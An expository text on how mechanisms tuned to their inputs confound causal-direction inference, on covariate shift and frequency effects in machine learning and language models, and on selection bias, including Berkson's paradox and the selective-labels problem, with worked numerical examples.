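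An S-shaped curve could match a bell-shaped distribution by chance, but cells would be much less likely to vary across a single eye in these particular ways unless something fitted them to their inputs. The measurements do not show whether this fitting happened through evolution or as each mouse grew up.

### How tuning misleads tests of causal direction

Some statistical methods use the independence principle to work out which of two variables is the cause, and tuning can make them give the wrong answer. Janzing, Hoyer and Schölkopf (2009), in *Telling cause from effect based on high-dimensional observations*, present one for variables with many components. Suppose Y = AX, where the matrix A is the mechanism and Σ is the covariance matrix of X. Write τ for the normalised trace of a matrix, which is the average of the entries on its diagonal. If nature chose A and Σ independently, then approximately

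τ(AΣAᵀ) = τ(Σ) · τ(AAᵀ).

If strong amplification is not concentrated on either the high-variance or the low-variance parts of the input, the average variance of the output equals the average variance of the input times the average squared amplification. The method checks this equality in both causal directions and selects the direction in which it holds more closely.

A whitening filter amplifies exactly the weak parts of the input. For the two points in the previous example, Σ = diag(4, 1/4) and A = diag(1/2, 2), where diag denotes a matrix with the listed entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table shows the rule applied in both directions.

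| | From image to retina (true) | From retina to image (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the supposed cause | diag(4, 1/4) | diag(1, 1) |
| Supposed mechanism | diag(1/2, 2) | diag(2, 1/2) |
| Average variance of the supposed cause | 2.125 | 1 |
| Average squared amplification | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| Average variance predicted for the effect | 4.52 | 2.125 |
| Actual average variance of the effect | 1 | 2.125 |

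The prediction is more than four times too high in the true direction but exactly right in the false one, so the method concludes that the retina's output causes the image. The match in the false direction is automatic because the supposed cause has the same variance in every component, so it makes no difference which components the mechanism amplifies.

This example uses two components to keep the arithmetic short, but the rule is meant for many components. With two, there are only two ways to pair the amplifications with the parts of the input. One is whitening, which gives an average output variance of 1, and the other gives 8.03. The predicted 4.52 is the average of the two and is close to neither, so we would expect a large deviation even if the pairing were random.

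With 100 components, half with a variance of 4 and half with a variance of 1/4, random pairing almost always gives a result near 4.52. The chance that it whitens the input completely is about 1 in 10²⁹. Janzing and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of a given deviation shrinks exponentially with the number of components. In their simulations with little noise, five components and ten samples were enough to identify the cause reliably.

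Adding components does not help if the filter is tuned. Whitening gives an average output variance of 1 however many components there are, so the method still gives the wrong cause, and with many components this wrong answer looks nearly certain. *Testing whether linear equations are causal* (2012) developed the method into a statistical test that becomes more reliable as components are added, and *Testing Causality for High Dimensional Data* (2023) proved further bounds on its errors, but these results also assume that the mechanism was chosen without regard to the input. The original experiments would not have revealed the problem, because Janzing and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits processed with random filters and standard blurring, neither of which was fitted to the images.

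As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe the idea, if input and mechanism are independent, their irregularities add up in the output rather than partly cancelling. Janzing and colleagues measure irregularity by how far a set of variances is from being equal in all directions. On their scale, the input and the filter in the example each score 0.75. An independent pair with those scores would typically give an output score of about 1.5, but the whitened output scores 0.

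Related methods fail in the same way. In *Telling cause from effect in deterministic linear dynamical systems*, Shajarisales, Janzing and colleagues (2015) extend the rule to time-varying signals, with frequencies in place of components. They note that someone could design a mechanism by hand that violates their criterion. Such a design would not affect Granger causality, an older method that tests whether one signal's past helps predict another. *Cause-effect inference through spectral independence in linear dynamical systems* (2021) shows that a signal with equal power at all frequencies meets the criterion for a cause whatever the filter.

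The blowfly's response curve poses the same problem for a method that deals with curved relationships. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that any cause with a uniform distribution satisfies the method's criterion, and that any continuous variable becomes uniform when transformed by its own cumulative distribution function. A cell that used all its responses equally often would therefore look like the cause of the contrast it responds to.

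An experiment would avoid these mistakes, because changing the image changes what the retina's cells do, while stimulating the cells does not change the scene in front of the animal.

### How quickly tuning follows the inputs

Laughlin's measurements show a match but not when it arose. Brenner, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2000), in *Adaptive Rescaling Maximizes Information Transmission*, presume that it arose over evolution or development. In their own experiment, they found tuning that takes seconds. They recorded from H1, a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion, while the fly watched a pattern of bars moving at randomly varying velocities. They then played the same movement with all velocities doubled, which raised the standard deviation from 2.3 to 4.6 degrees per second.

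The neuron's average firing rate rose only from 69 to 75 spikes per second when the range of velocities widened, whereas a neuron with a fixed response curve should have responded quite differently. The two response curves differed when plotted against velocity but coincided when Brenner and colleagues divided each velocity by the standard deviation (and each firing rate by its average), so the neuron had stretched its curve to fit the wider range. With faster movements, the same rescaling occurred at standard deviations from 18 to 180 degrees per second, but it failed when velocities became too high for the cell to follow.

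Brenner and colleagues also calculated how much information the neuron would have transmitted if its curve had been stretched more or less, and found the maximum at the actual stretch. This shows that the curve's scale was the best for its shape, but not that the shape itself maximises information. The result is therefore compatible with Park and Pillow's finding that a different goal better explains the shape of H1's curve.

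The adjustment took several seconds, and its duration differed between increases and decreases. Brenner and colleagues mention preliminary experiments by Adrienne Fairhall and others that suggested the adjustment may not have a single timescale.

In H1, the input distribution still influences the mechanism. A velocity of 4.6 degrees per second is two standard deviations from the mean in the slower film and one in the faster film, so the neuron responds to it differently. According to Beretta, structural causal models usually assume that a mechanism depends only on the values of its inputs, not on properties such as their mean or variance. H1 violates this assumption if the model's only input is the present velocity. With the recent spread of velocities as a second input, one rule could cover both films, but it would not apply in the first seconds after the spread changes or at velocities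 beyond the neuron's range.

The timescale of the tuning determines what we should expect when inputs change.

| When the tuning happens | What the mechanism does when inputs change | What happens to performance |
|---|---|---|
| Over generations | Stays the same for an animal's whole life | Falls, and recovers only if selection reshapes the mechanism in its descendants |
| During development | Stays the same in adults but differs in animals that grow up with the new inputs | Falls in adults but not in animals raised with the new inputs |
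| Within seconds | Changes once the animal has met enough of the new inputs | Dips and then recovers, unless the new inputs are outside the range the cells can follow |

Codes can differ in the same way. The four-symbol code could be fixed in a chip, set once when each device is installed, or continually recalculated from the latest symbols. A fixed code keeps P(Y|X) the same and loses efficiency when the messages change. A continually recalculated code regains its efficiency, but 0 no longer always stands for A, so a receiver that does not know about the update will misread the messages. Similarly, a given firing rate in H1 stands for one velocity when motion is slow and another when it is fast.

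Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by observing one animal in one environment, so they look for animals whose inputs change. The tiger salamander begins life in water and usually moves to land as an adult. In *Natural images and contrast encoding in bipolar cells in the retina*, Burkhardt, Fahey and Sikora (2006) recorded from 57 bipolar cells in land-phase salamanders. These cells pass signals from the light receptors to the rest of the retina. On average, their responses to contrast were very similar to those of bipolar cells in salamanders still living in water, which suggests that the move to land does not retune the average response curve.

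The inputs probably do change between water and land. *Spatiotemporal visual statistics of aquatic environments in the natural habitats of zebrafish* (Cai, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compared underwater videos from north-eastern India with videos of the land nearby. The variance of contrast was 0.23 under water and 0.75 on land, so the standard deviation was about 1.8 times as large on land. A cell that rescaled as fully as H1 does would need a response curve about 1.8 times as wide there. But the videos came from zebrafish habitats, and the difference may be smaller in the ponds where salamanders live.

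The salamander result also leaves several explanations open. Evolution may have produced one curve that works tolerably well in both environments. In fairly bright light, at 20 candelas per square metre, the curves matched the distribution of contrasts in natural scenes, but in dimmer light they were much too shallow, so whether the cells count as tuned depends on the lighting. Individual cells also varied greatly, and together they covered the contrasts found in nature, so the mix of cells could have changed without changing the average. The cells were responding to flashes in a laboratory, so the recordings cannot show whether the cells adjust within seconds to the contrasts of a pond or a forest.

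## Models tuned to their training data by learning

Machine learning fits a function to its usual inputs much as evolution fits an eye, but within one training run. The learned function is easy to confuse with the world's mechanism, P(Y|X), which produces outcomes Y from causes X. The learned function is fitted to examples of that mechanism and produces predictions from the same inputs. It can depend on the input distribution, P(X), even when the world's mechanism does not.

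### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true mechanism is y = x², without noise, and a learner can only fit straight lines. Least squares picks the line with the smallest average squared error on the training inputs. The line's slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, and the line passes through the point where x and y equal their means.

If the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the covariance and the variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through (1/2, 1/3), which makes it x − 1/6. If the inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, the covariance is 1/4 and the variance is still 1/12, so the slope is 3. This line passes through (3/2, 7/3), which makes it 3x − 13/6.

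| | Trained on inputs from 0 to 1 | Trained on inputs from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | x − 1/6 | 3x − 13/6 |
| Prediction at x = 2, where the truth is 4 | 1.83 | 3.83 |
| Average squared error from 0 to 1 | 0.006 | 1.34 |
| Average squared error from 1 to 2 | 1.34 | 0.006 |

Each line's average squared error is 241 times as large on the other range as on its own. The squaring rule is the same in both ranges, so the change of range is a covariate shift.

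The line also contains information about its training inputs. For inputs spread symmetrically around a mean m with variance v, least squares gives a slope of 2m and an intercept of v − m². Someone who knows the true curve and sees the line 3x − 13/6 can therefore work out that the training inputs had a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1/12. If the learner keeps retraining, new inputs will also change the line, which is dependence by influence. Once engineers freeze the line, only dependence by information remains.

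### When the training inputs stop mattering

Now suppose the learner can use any curve of the form a + bx + cx². Without noise, any three different inputs are enough to recover x² exactly, so both training ranges give the same answer. Statisticians call a model well-specified if it can represent the true function, and misspecified if it cannot.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof for models that predict probabilities, and credits the original analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the true distribution P(Y|X = x) has the lowest expected loss at any single x. Any other distribution has a higher expected loss, and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A function that is best at every x is also best on average, however often each x occurs. A straight line cannot be best at every x, so where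 it fits well depends on P(X).

With noisy data, the training inputs matter even to a well-specified model until there are enough examples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable. They proved that its excess loss on new inputs is at most proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

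Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training examples and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely the training inputs and the new inputs, respectively, would pin down the parameters.

For the curve a + bx + cx² with normal noise, the trace is 3 if the learner trains and works on inputs from 1 to 2, but 255 if it trains on inputs from 0 to 1 and works on inputs from 1 to 2. The second learner needs about 85 times as many examples to do equally well, even though its model includes the true curve. Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method improves on maximum likelihood here by more than a constant factor.

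### Reweighting the training data

A learner restricted to straight lines can sometimes be helped by changing how much each training example counts. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied the weights

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

If an input is three times as common in use as it was in training, its error gets a weight of three. The weighted average of the training errors is then an unbiased estimate of the average error on the new inputs.

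Suppose nine tenths of the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest evenly between 1 and 2. Ordinary least squares fits a line that predicts 2.79 at x = 2. If the model will be used only on inputs from 1 to 2, the weights are 0 for the lower range and 10 for the upper one, and the fitted line becomes 3x − 13/6, which predicts 3.83. But only about 100 of every 1,000 examples then affect the fit, so noise in those examples has more effect. This is why Ge and colleagues advise against weighting for well-specified models, which do not need it.

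Reweighting fails if the training data contain no inputs from 1 to 2. P_old(x) is then zero where the model will be used, and every training example gets a weight of zero. Other weights would not help, because the best line for any weighting of examples between 0 and 1 crosses the curve twice in that range, and no such line predicts more than 3 at x = 2. Even when reweighting succeeds, it produces a line tuned to a different set of inputs, and the next shift will require new weights.

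### Likely and unlikely text

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in text from the internet, so the frequency of different kinds of text corresponds to P(X). McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested whether this frequency affects performance on tasks where it should be irrelevant. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a simple rule can solve. In one, the models had to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet.

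To vary the answers but not the rule, they started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, and very unlikely versions by also shuffling the words. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy at the two extremes. (For acronyms, the answers were common and rare words instead of sentences.)

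| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | 67% |

In the cipher task, the encoded texts were about equally improbable in all conditions, so the difference came from the answers. The article task is weaker evidence because its input and answer are nearly the same text, so their probabilities vary together.

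Decoding runs from effect to cause, since the original sentence determines the encoded one. Base rates can properly matter in that direction, as they do for an ambiguous handwritten digit. But an encoded sentence has only one correct decoding, so anyone applying the rule could ignore how common the answer is. McCoy and colleagues explain GPT-4's errors by its imperfect knowledge of the rule. By Bayes' rule, the most probable answer is the one that maximises

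P(input | answer) · P(answer).

Suppose that a sentence ends in "owl" where one would expect "own", and that a model's rough version of the cipher favours "owl" by 50 to 1. If "own" is 10,000 times as common in that position, the overall odds still favour "own" by 200 to 1. A model with an exact version of the cipher would rule out "own", however common it was. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own" in such a sentence.

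The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of the same likely sentences for a shift of 1 and 76 per cent for a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent for a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online, and GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent on all the others. In sorting, its accuracy was 80 per cent for alphabetical order and 32 per cent for reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. For numbers, it scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending order, which are mentioned about equally often.

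### How much of the effect remains

These experiments prompted for an answer without step-by-step reasoning, and their scores are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team tested whether a different kind of training removes the pattern. They repeated some of the tasks with o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, where GPT-4 had scored 3 per cent.

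The probability of the answer still affected o1's performance. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens (pieces of text) when the answer was unlikely. The gap between common and rare tasks returned on harder examples, such as sorting words that all began with the letter i. Near-perfect scores on easy examples can therefore hide this gap.

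*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) came closer to separating knowledge of a rule from its use. GPT-4o decoded all 25 English texts in a cipher that shifts each letter 3 places along the alphabet, but only 7 of 25 texts made of nonsense words. Yet when asked which letter replaces which, it gave correct tables for both kinds of text, and the decoding programs it wrote always worked. Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorised how common words look in this cipher. A general bias towards English would produce the same gap, and their data are consistent with both explanations.

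The same bias can affect a model's reasoning. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, decoded none of the nonsense texts. It often rejected its own answers because they were not English, and ran out of tokens before reaching a final answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included similar doubts about the one nonsense text Musawi and Lu gave it, but it decoded the text correctly.

Two more papers find traces of the effect in other settings. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings gave no evidence for any particular shift, but each model consistently gave some shifts more probability than others. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically written instructions for a task helped most on uncommon shifts, perhaps because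 they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. However, GPT-4o did worse with the instructions at a shift of 10.

The effect is also uneven. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested the same points of grammar with frequent and rare words. When asked directly about sentences testing one rule for words like "himself", six models scored an average of 90.5 per cent with frequent words and 72.6 per cent with the rarest. On some other constructions, the probabilities models gave to sentences indicated grammaticality as well with rare words as with frequent ones.

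### Does a large enough training set solve the problem?

Making a model larger does not necessarily remove its dependence on P(X). Ge and colleagues argue that modern models can represent so many functions that they are "approximately" well-specified, and a well-specified model with enough data does not depend on P(X). But rare inputs provide few examples, so a model that can represent the right function may still not learn it for those inputs.

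Programming languages offer a test, because the same problem can be posed in a common language or a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) took 80 problems that the best models solved every time in Python and JavaScript, and asked for solutions in five obscure languages, with full documentation supplied. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, labels about 685,000 projects as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. The best score in any of the obscure languages was 11.2 per cent, and giving the models three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

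The inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, so rarity is not the only explanation. The scores also don't follow the number of projects. The best result came in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, while no model solved anything in Whitespace, which has 125.

A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) let models run and correct their programs any number of times. On four of the languages, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting now solved 99.7 per cent of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 per cent, and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3 per cent. The rarity of inputs in training therefore does not set a fixed limit on what a model can do.

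In Brainfuck, however, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code, which moved most of the work into a familiar language. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, the number of problems solved out of 80 fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 did nearly as well when it wrote the generating program in JavaScript or Rust as in Python. Part of the drop must come from the difficulty of Brainfuck itself, in which a programmer has to keep track of every memory cell by hand, so the experiment does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

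A larger training set will reduce errors on rare inputs but won't necessarily close the gap between rare and common ones. If one training example in a million concerns some task, ten times as much data of the same kind will contain ten times as many examples of that task, but they will still be one in a million. A model can then score nearly perfectly on easy versions of both common and rare tasks but do worse on the rare ones when the versions are harder, as o1 did. Developers can add examples of rare tasks, but only of those they think of.

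Training on more public text does not help with some inputs. Sharma and colleagues give the examples of companies' internal programming languages and private configuration files, which a model may first encounter when it is in use. The model then has no relevant examples to reweight, like the line trained only on inputs from 0 to 1. An agent that can run its code can collect new examples, but they help only if it can use them. With unlimited test runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 4 of 80 Brainfuck problems. A library of helper code raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 64, but raised Haiku only to 7.

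## Selection: when entering the data depends on the outcome

Rare inputs leave few examples in a training set. A filter can have a similar effect by letting some cases into the data and keeping others out, as when a hospital admits some patients or a bank approves some loans. Statisticians call this selection. If the filter depends on the outcome, an input distribution and a mechanism that are independent in the world will look connected in the data. (Natural selection also filters by outcome, but it reshapes the mechanism itself, whereas a filter on data changes only what an observer sees.)

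### How a filter connects inputs and mechanism

Write S = 1 for a case that enters the data. By Bayes' rule, the inputs among these cases follow

P(x|S=1) ∝ P(x) · Σ_y P(y|x) · P(S=1|x,y).

The sum is the probability that a case with input x gets through the filter. It contains the mechanism P(y|x), so a change in the mechanism can alter the inputs in the data even if P(X) stays the same. The outcomes among the kept cases follow

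P(y|x,S=1) = P(y|x) · P(S=1|x,y) / P(S=1|x).

If the filter depends only on the cause, P(S=1|x,y) equals P(S=1|x), so the two terms cancel and selection produces a covariate shift that leaves P(y|x) unchanged. If the filter depends on the outcome, the terms do not cancel, and selection changes P(y|x).

Suppose that half of a factory's 1,000 workers handle a solvent (X = 1), and that 60 per cent of them get a rash (Y = 1), compared with 20 per cent of the other workers. The factory's doctor records every worker with a rash but only a quarter of those without one. The records then contain 350 workers who handle the solvent (300 with a rash and 50 without) and 200 who do not (100 with and 100 without). The table compares these records with those of a doctor who records everyone who handles the solvent and a quarter of everyone else.

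| | All workers | Records filtered by rash | Records filtered by solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who handle the solvent | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Rash rate without the solvent | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rash rate with the solvent | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Now the factory switches to a harmless solvent, and the rash rate among those who handle it falls to 0.20. In the records filtered by rash, the share who handle the solvent drops from 0.64 to 0.50. Someone who saw only these records might conclude that the factory had moved people to other jobs, although as many workers handle the solvent as before.

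This looks like dependence by influence, but in only one direction. P(x) does not appear in the second formula, so the rash rates in the records would stay at 0.50 and 0.86 if the factory put more people on the original solvent. A model trained on the records would still predict those rates correctly after that change, as long as the doctor kept the same habits, but it would greatly overestimate the risk to the workforce as a whole.

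The filter can also lead a method to infer the wrong causal direction. Because the filter depends only on Y, it does not change P(X|Y), and three quarters of the workers with a rash handle the solvent both in the factory and in the records. Both factors of P(X)P(Y|X) differ between the factory and the records, but in P(Y)P(X|Y) only P(Y) differs. A method that prefers the direction with the fewest changed factors would therefore infer that rashes cause workers to handle the solvent.

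### Berkson's paradox

A filter that depends on two variables can make them look related even if neither affects the other. Joseph Berkson described this in 1946 for hospital patients, whose diseases influence whether they are in hospital. This matters in practice because many researchers look for their comparison group inside the hospital instead of in the population it serves, as *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* notes.

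In a case from the 1950s, the data included only people who had died. A professor named Henschen had claimed, based on autopsies, that people with hardened arteries (arteriosclerosis) were less likely to have cancer. *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician's recollections, describes how its author and the physician Willem van der Linden responded with a simple numerical example showing that different risks of dying could produce Henschen's pattern even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living.

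An invented example illustrates the same point. Among 100,000 people, 20 per cent have arteriosclerosis and 5 per cent have cancer, independently of each other. People with neither disease have a 1 per cent risk of dying in a given year. Arteriosclerosis adds 4 percentage points to this risk, and cancer adds 19.

| | People | Risk of dying | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 76,000 | 1% | 760 |
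| Arteriosclerosis only | 19,000 | 5% | 950 |
| Cancer only | 4,000 | 20% | 800 |
| Both | 1,000 | 24% | 240 |

A pathologist who examined every body would find arteriosclerosis in 23 per cent of those with cancer and 56 per cent of those without. In this population, people who die without cancer have often died of arteriosclerosis.

The size of the distortion follows from the risks. Selection multiplies the odds ratio between the two diseases, which is 1 when they are unrelated, by

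(0.24 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.24,

that is, by the risks for both and for neither, divided by the risks for each disease alone. The distortion disappears only if this factor equals 1, so two diseases can each affect survival without becoming associated among the dead, provided their effects on the risk multiply. If having both is deadlier than that, the false association is positive.

Van der Linden and his co-author showed that the autopsies were compatible with the diseases being unrelated, but not that the diseases are unrelated. The same uncertainty affects research on smoking and rheumatoid arthritis. Smoking raises the risk of developing the disease, yet some studies of patients have found no association between smoking and how fast the disease progresses, or even an inverse one. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* mentions two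 possible explanations. Nicotine may reduce inflammation, or the pattern may come from studying only people who have the disease. Patients who never smoked must have developed the disease for some other reason, which may also make it progress faster.

A larger sample does not remove selection bias if it is selected in the same way. In a teaching example from *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, students who read 10,000 randomly chosen medical charts find no association between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, while classmates who read only charts from the rheumatology clinic find a negative one. Most of the clinic's patients came because they had one condition or the other, which produces the negative association.

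### Causal models with an unrecorded filter

Often nobody has recorded how the cases were selected, and researchers may not know that any selection took place. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows how to build a causal model of the selected cases without describing the selection process in detail.

The main example is a car mechanic. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose one battery in ten is flat and one starter in ten is broken, independently. The mechanic sees only the 19 per cent of cars that fail to start. Of these, 47 per cent have only a flat battery, 47 per cent have only a broken starter, and 5 per cent have both faults. If every battery in the country were charged, 90 per cent of all cars would start, but if every battery in the garage were charged, only 47 per cent of the cars there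 would start.

The rule that a car needs both a working battery and a working starter is the same in the garage as on the road. The noise terms, which determine which parts are faulty, have a different distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore merge the noise terms that selection has made dependent, replace their distribution with the one that holds among selected cases, and remove the filter from the model. In the graph, a two-headed arrow between battery and starter marks the dependence. Such arrows usually represent a hidden common cause, but here they can also represent selection.

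This changes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are dependent, one causes the other or they share a cause. Chen and colleagues point out that selection can also make variables dependent. They apply this to an analysis by von Kügelgen and others of COVID-19 deaths in China and Italy in early 2020, where patients' ages were associated with their countries. The original graph had an arrow from country to age, which implies that sending random people to Italy would immediately change their ages. A two-headed arrow avoids that implication. It allows for the possibilities that the two countries' populations already differed in age, because people had to survive until 2020 to be counted, and that age and country both affected who became infected.

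The simplified model gives correct answers about interventions on anything that does not affect the filter. The mechanic can use it because charging a battery today does not change which cars broke down yesterday. For causes of selection, "the effect among selected cases" can mean two things. Suppose a course raises a test score by 2 points, and a later grade equals the test score plus 1 point for anyone who took the course. We study only people who scored 10. Those who took the course have grades 1 point higher than those who did not. But if the people who scored 10 without the course had taken it, their scores would have risen to 12 and their grades would have been 3 points higher. The simplified model gives the second answer, 3 points. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary structural causal model can represent the first kind of answer for every cause of selection, so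 they mark these variables as ones users should not intervene on.

### Experiments on selected subjects

Randomised experiments can also have this problem, because researchers usually choose their subjects before they intervene. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Dai et al., 2025) shows that this order matters for working out what causes what.

They imagine a clinical trial that measures blood glucose and hearing, each on a scale from 1 to 2. The two are unrelated in the population, but both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and the trial admits only people with the disease, whose scores add up to at least 3. The treatment lowers a patient's glucose by 0.5. Among untreated patients with a glucose level of 1.4, hearing scores lie between 1.6 and 2. Treated patients with that level started at 1.9, so their hearing scores lie between 1.1 and 2.

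The treatment has therefore changed the distribution of hearing given glucose but not the overall distribution of hearing. Researchers normally see this pattern when they intervene on an effect and leave its cause alone, so a standard algorithm would report that hearing influences blood glucose. Adding a selection variable to the usual graph does not correct this error, because that graph describes people who are treated first and filtered afterwards. It predicts the opposite pattern, in which the overall distribution of hearing changes but its distribution given glucose does not.

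In another of their examples, shrubs attract birds and birds eat pests. An ecologist chooses fields with many pests and plants more shrubs there. Afterwards, shrubs and pests are associated even among fields with equal numbers of birds, as if the shrubs repelled pests directly. The distribution of birds given shrubs and that of pests given birds also change, although the ecologist altered only the shrubs. This happens because choosing fields by their pests makes the unrecorded influences on all three variables depend on one another, and the planting reveals that dependence. Someone who trusted the independence principle would wrongly infer that the intervention had disturbed several mechanisms.

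Dai and colleagues solve this by giving each affected variable two copies, one from before the intervention and one from after, with the same noise. The filter acts on the earlier copy, and researchers observe the later one. CDIS, an algorithm based on graphs with these paired copies, was right about more than 70 per cent of the causal arrows it reported in most simulated settings, while earlier methods generally stayed below 65 per cent. The simulations followed Dai and colleagues' own model of selection, which favours CDIS, and CDIS assumes that there are no hidden common causes. CDIS also cannot resolve every case. For example, an experiment on glucose alone cannot distinguish selection from a real effect of hearing on glucose, but a further experiment on hearing can.

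### Decisions that hide outcomes

In many data sets, somebody's decision about each case determines whether its outcome is recorded. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Police records have a similar gap where officers rarely patrol, and police may also use those records to decide where to patrol later. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) points out that AI systems for such decisions are hard to evaluate because the data come from the decision process that the systems are supposed to improve.

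Although a judge cannot see the future, the filter can depend on the outcome through information that the data leave out. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Half have a relative in the courtroom, and 10 per cent of these would miss their trial if released, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The judge notices the relatives and releases 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. Of the 600 people released, 120 miss their trial, which is 20 per cent. A model trained on the court's records would predict 20 per cent for everybody, but if the court released everybody, 30 per cent would miss their trial. In terms of the selection formula, the judge released 40 per cent of those who would miss their trial and 69 per cent of those who would attend.

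The decision-maker may not be the only person who helps determine whose outcomes enter the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge sets bail, the defendant's ability to pay also affects whether the court sees the outcome. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy note in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) that borrowers may also turn down a loan for private reasons.

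Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method for comparing a model with human judges that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 180 miss their trial, and a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000, of whom 110 do. We take the lenient judge's 900, let the model pick the 200 it considers riskiest, and treat them as detained. If 80 of those 200 missed their trial, 100 absences remain among 700 releases, so the model has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The calculation uses only outcomes that the court observed. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the method showed that algorithms can outperform some judges. However, it tests the model together with the lenient judge, who has already detained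 100 people, and it cannot evaluate a policy that releases more than 90 per cent of defendants.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) also used differences between judges in their study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In one simulation, decisions based on an algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. These percentages depend on assumptions about how people whom the judges jailed would have behaved if released, so they are less certain than the finding that judges released some people whom the algorithm had correctly identified as high-risk.

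### When weighting can undo the selection

If we know the probability with which each case entered the data, we can correct for the filter by giving the case a weight of

1 / P(S=1|x,y).

Inverse probability weighting corrects for this selection. The factory's doctor recorded a quarter of the workers without a rash, so each recorded worker without a rash should count four times. The 50 who handle the solvent then stand for 200, and the 100 who don't stand for 400, which restores the true rash rates of 0.60 and 0.20. Up to a constant, these are Shimodaira's weights for covariate shift, with the unfiltered population as the new distribution, except that they may depend on the outcome as well as the input.

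Courts do not publish release probabilities, but researchers can estimate them if the data contain everything relevant that the judge saw. With the relatives on record, researchers can weight each of the 45 absences in the first group by 1/0.9 and each of the 75 in the second by 1/0.3, which gives 50 + 250 = 300 out of 1,000, the correct number. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states the two conditions formally. Labels must be missing at random given the recorded variables, and every kind of case must have a probability of selection above some positive minimum. Without restrictions on how selection works, the data narrow the answer only to a range.

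The second condition fails if the judge never releases anyone without a relative in court. The court records then show 50 absences among the 500 defendants in the first group (once weighted) and no outcomes for the other 500. If none of those 500 would miss their trial, the overall rate is 5 per cent, and if all of them would, it is 55 per cent. Both possibilities produce the same records, so no method can tell them apart from the records alone, however many years they cover. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that we should expect such gaps when experts do the selecting, for example because some defendants are ineligible for bail.

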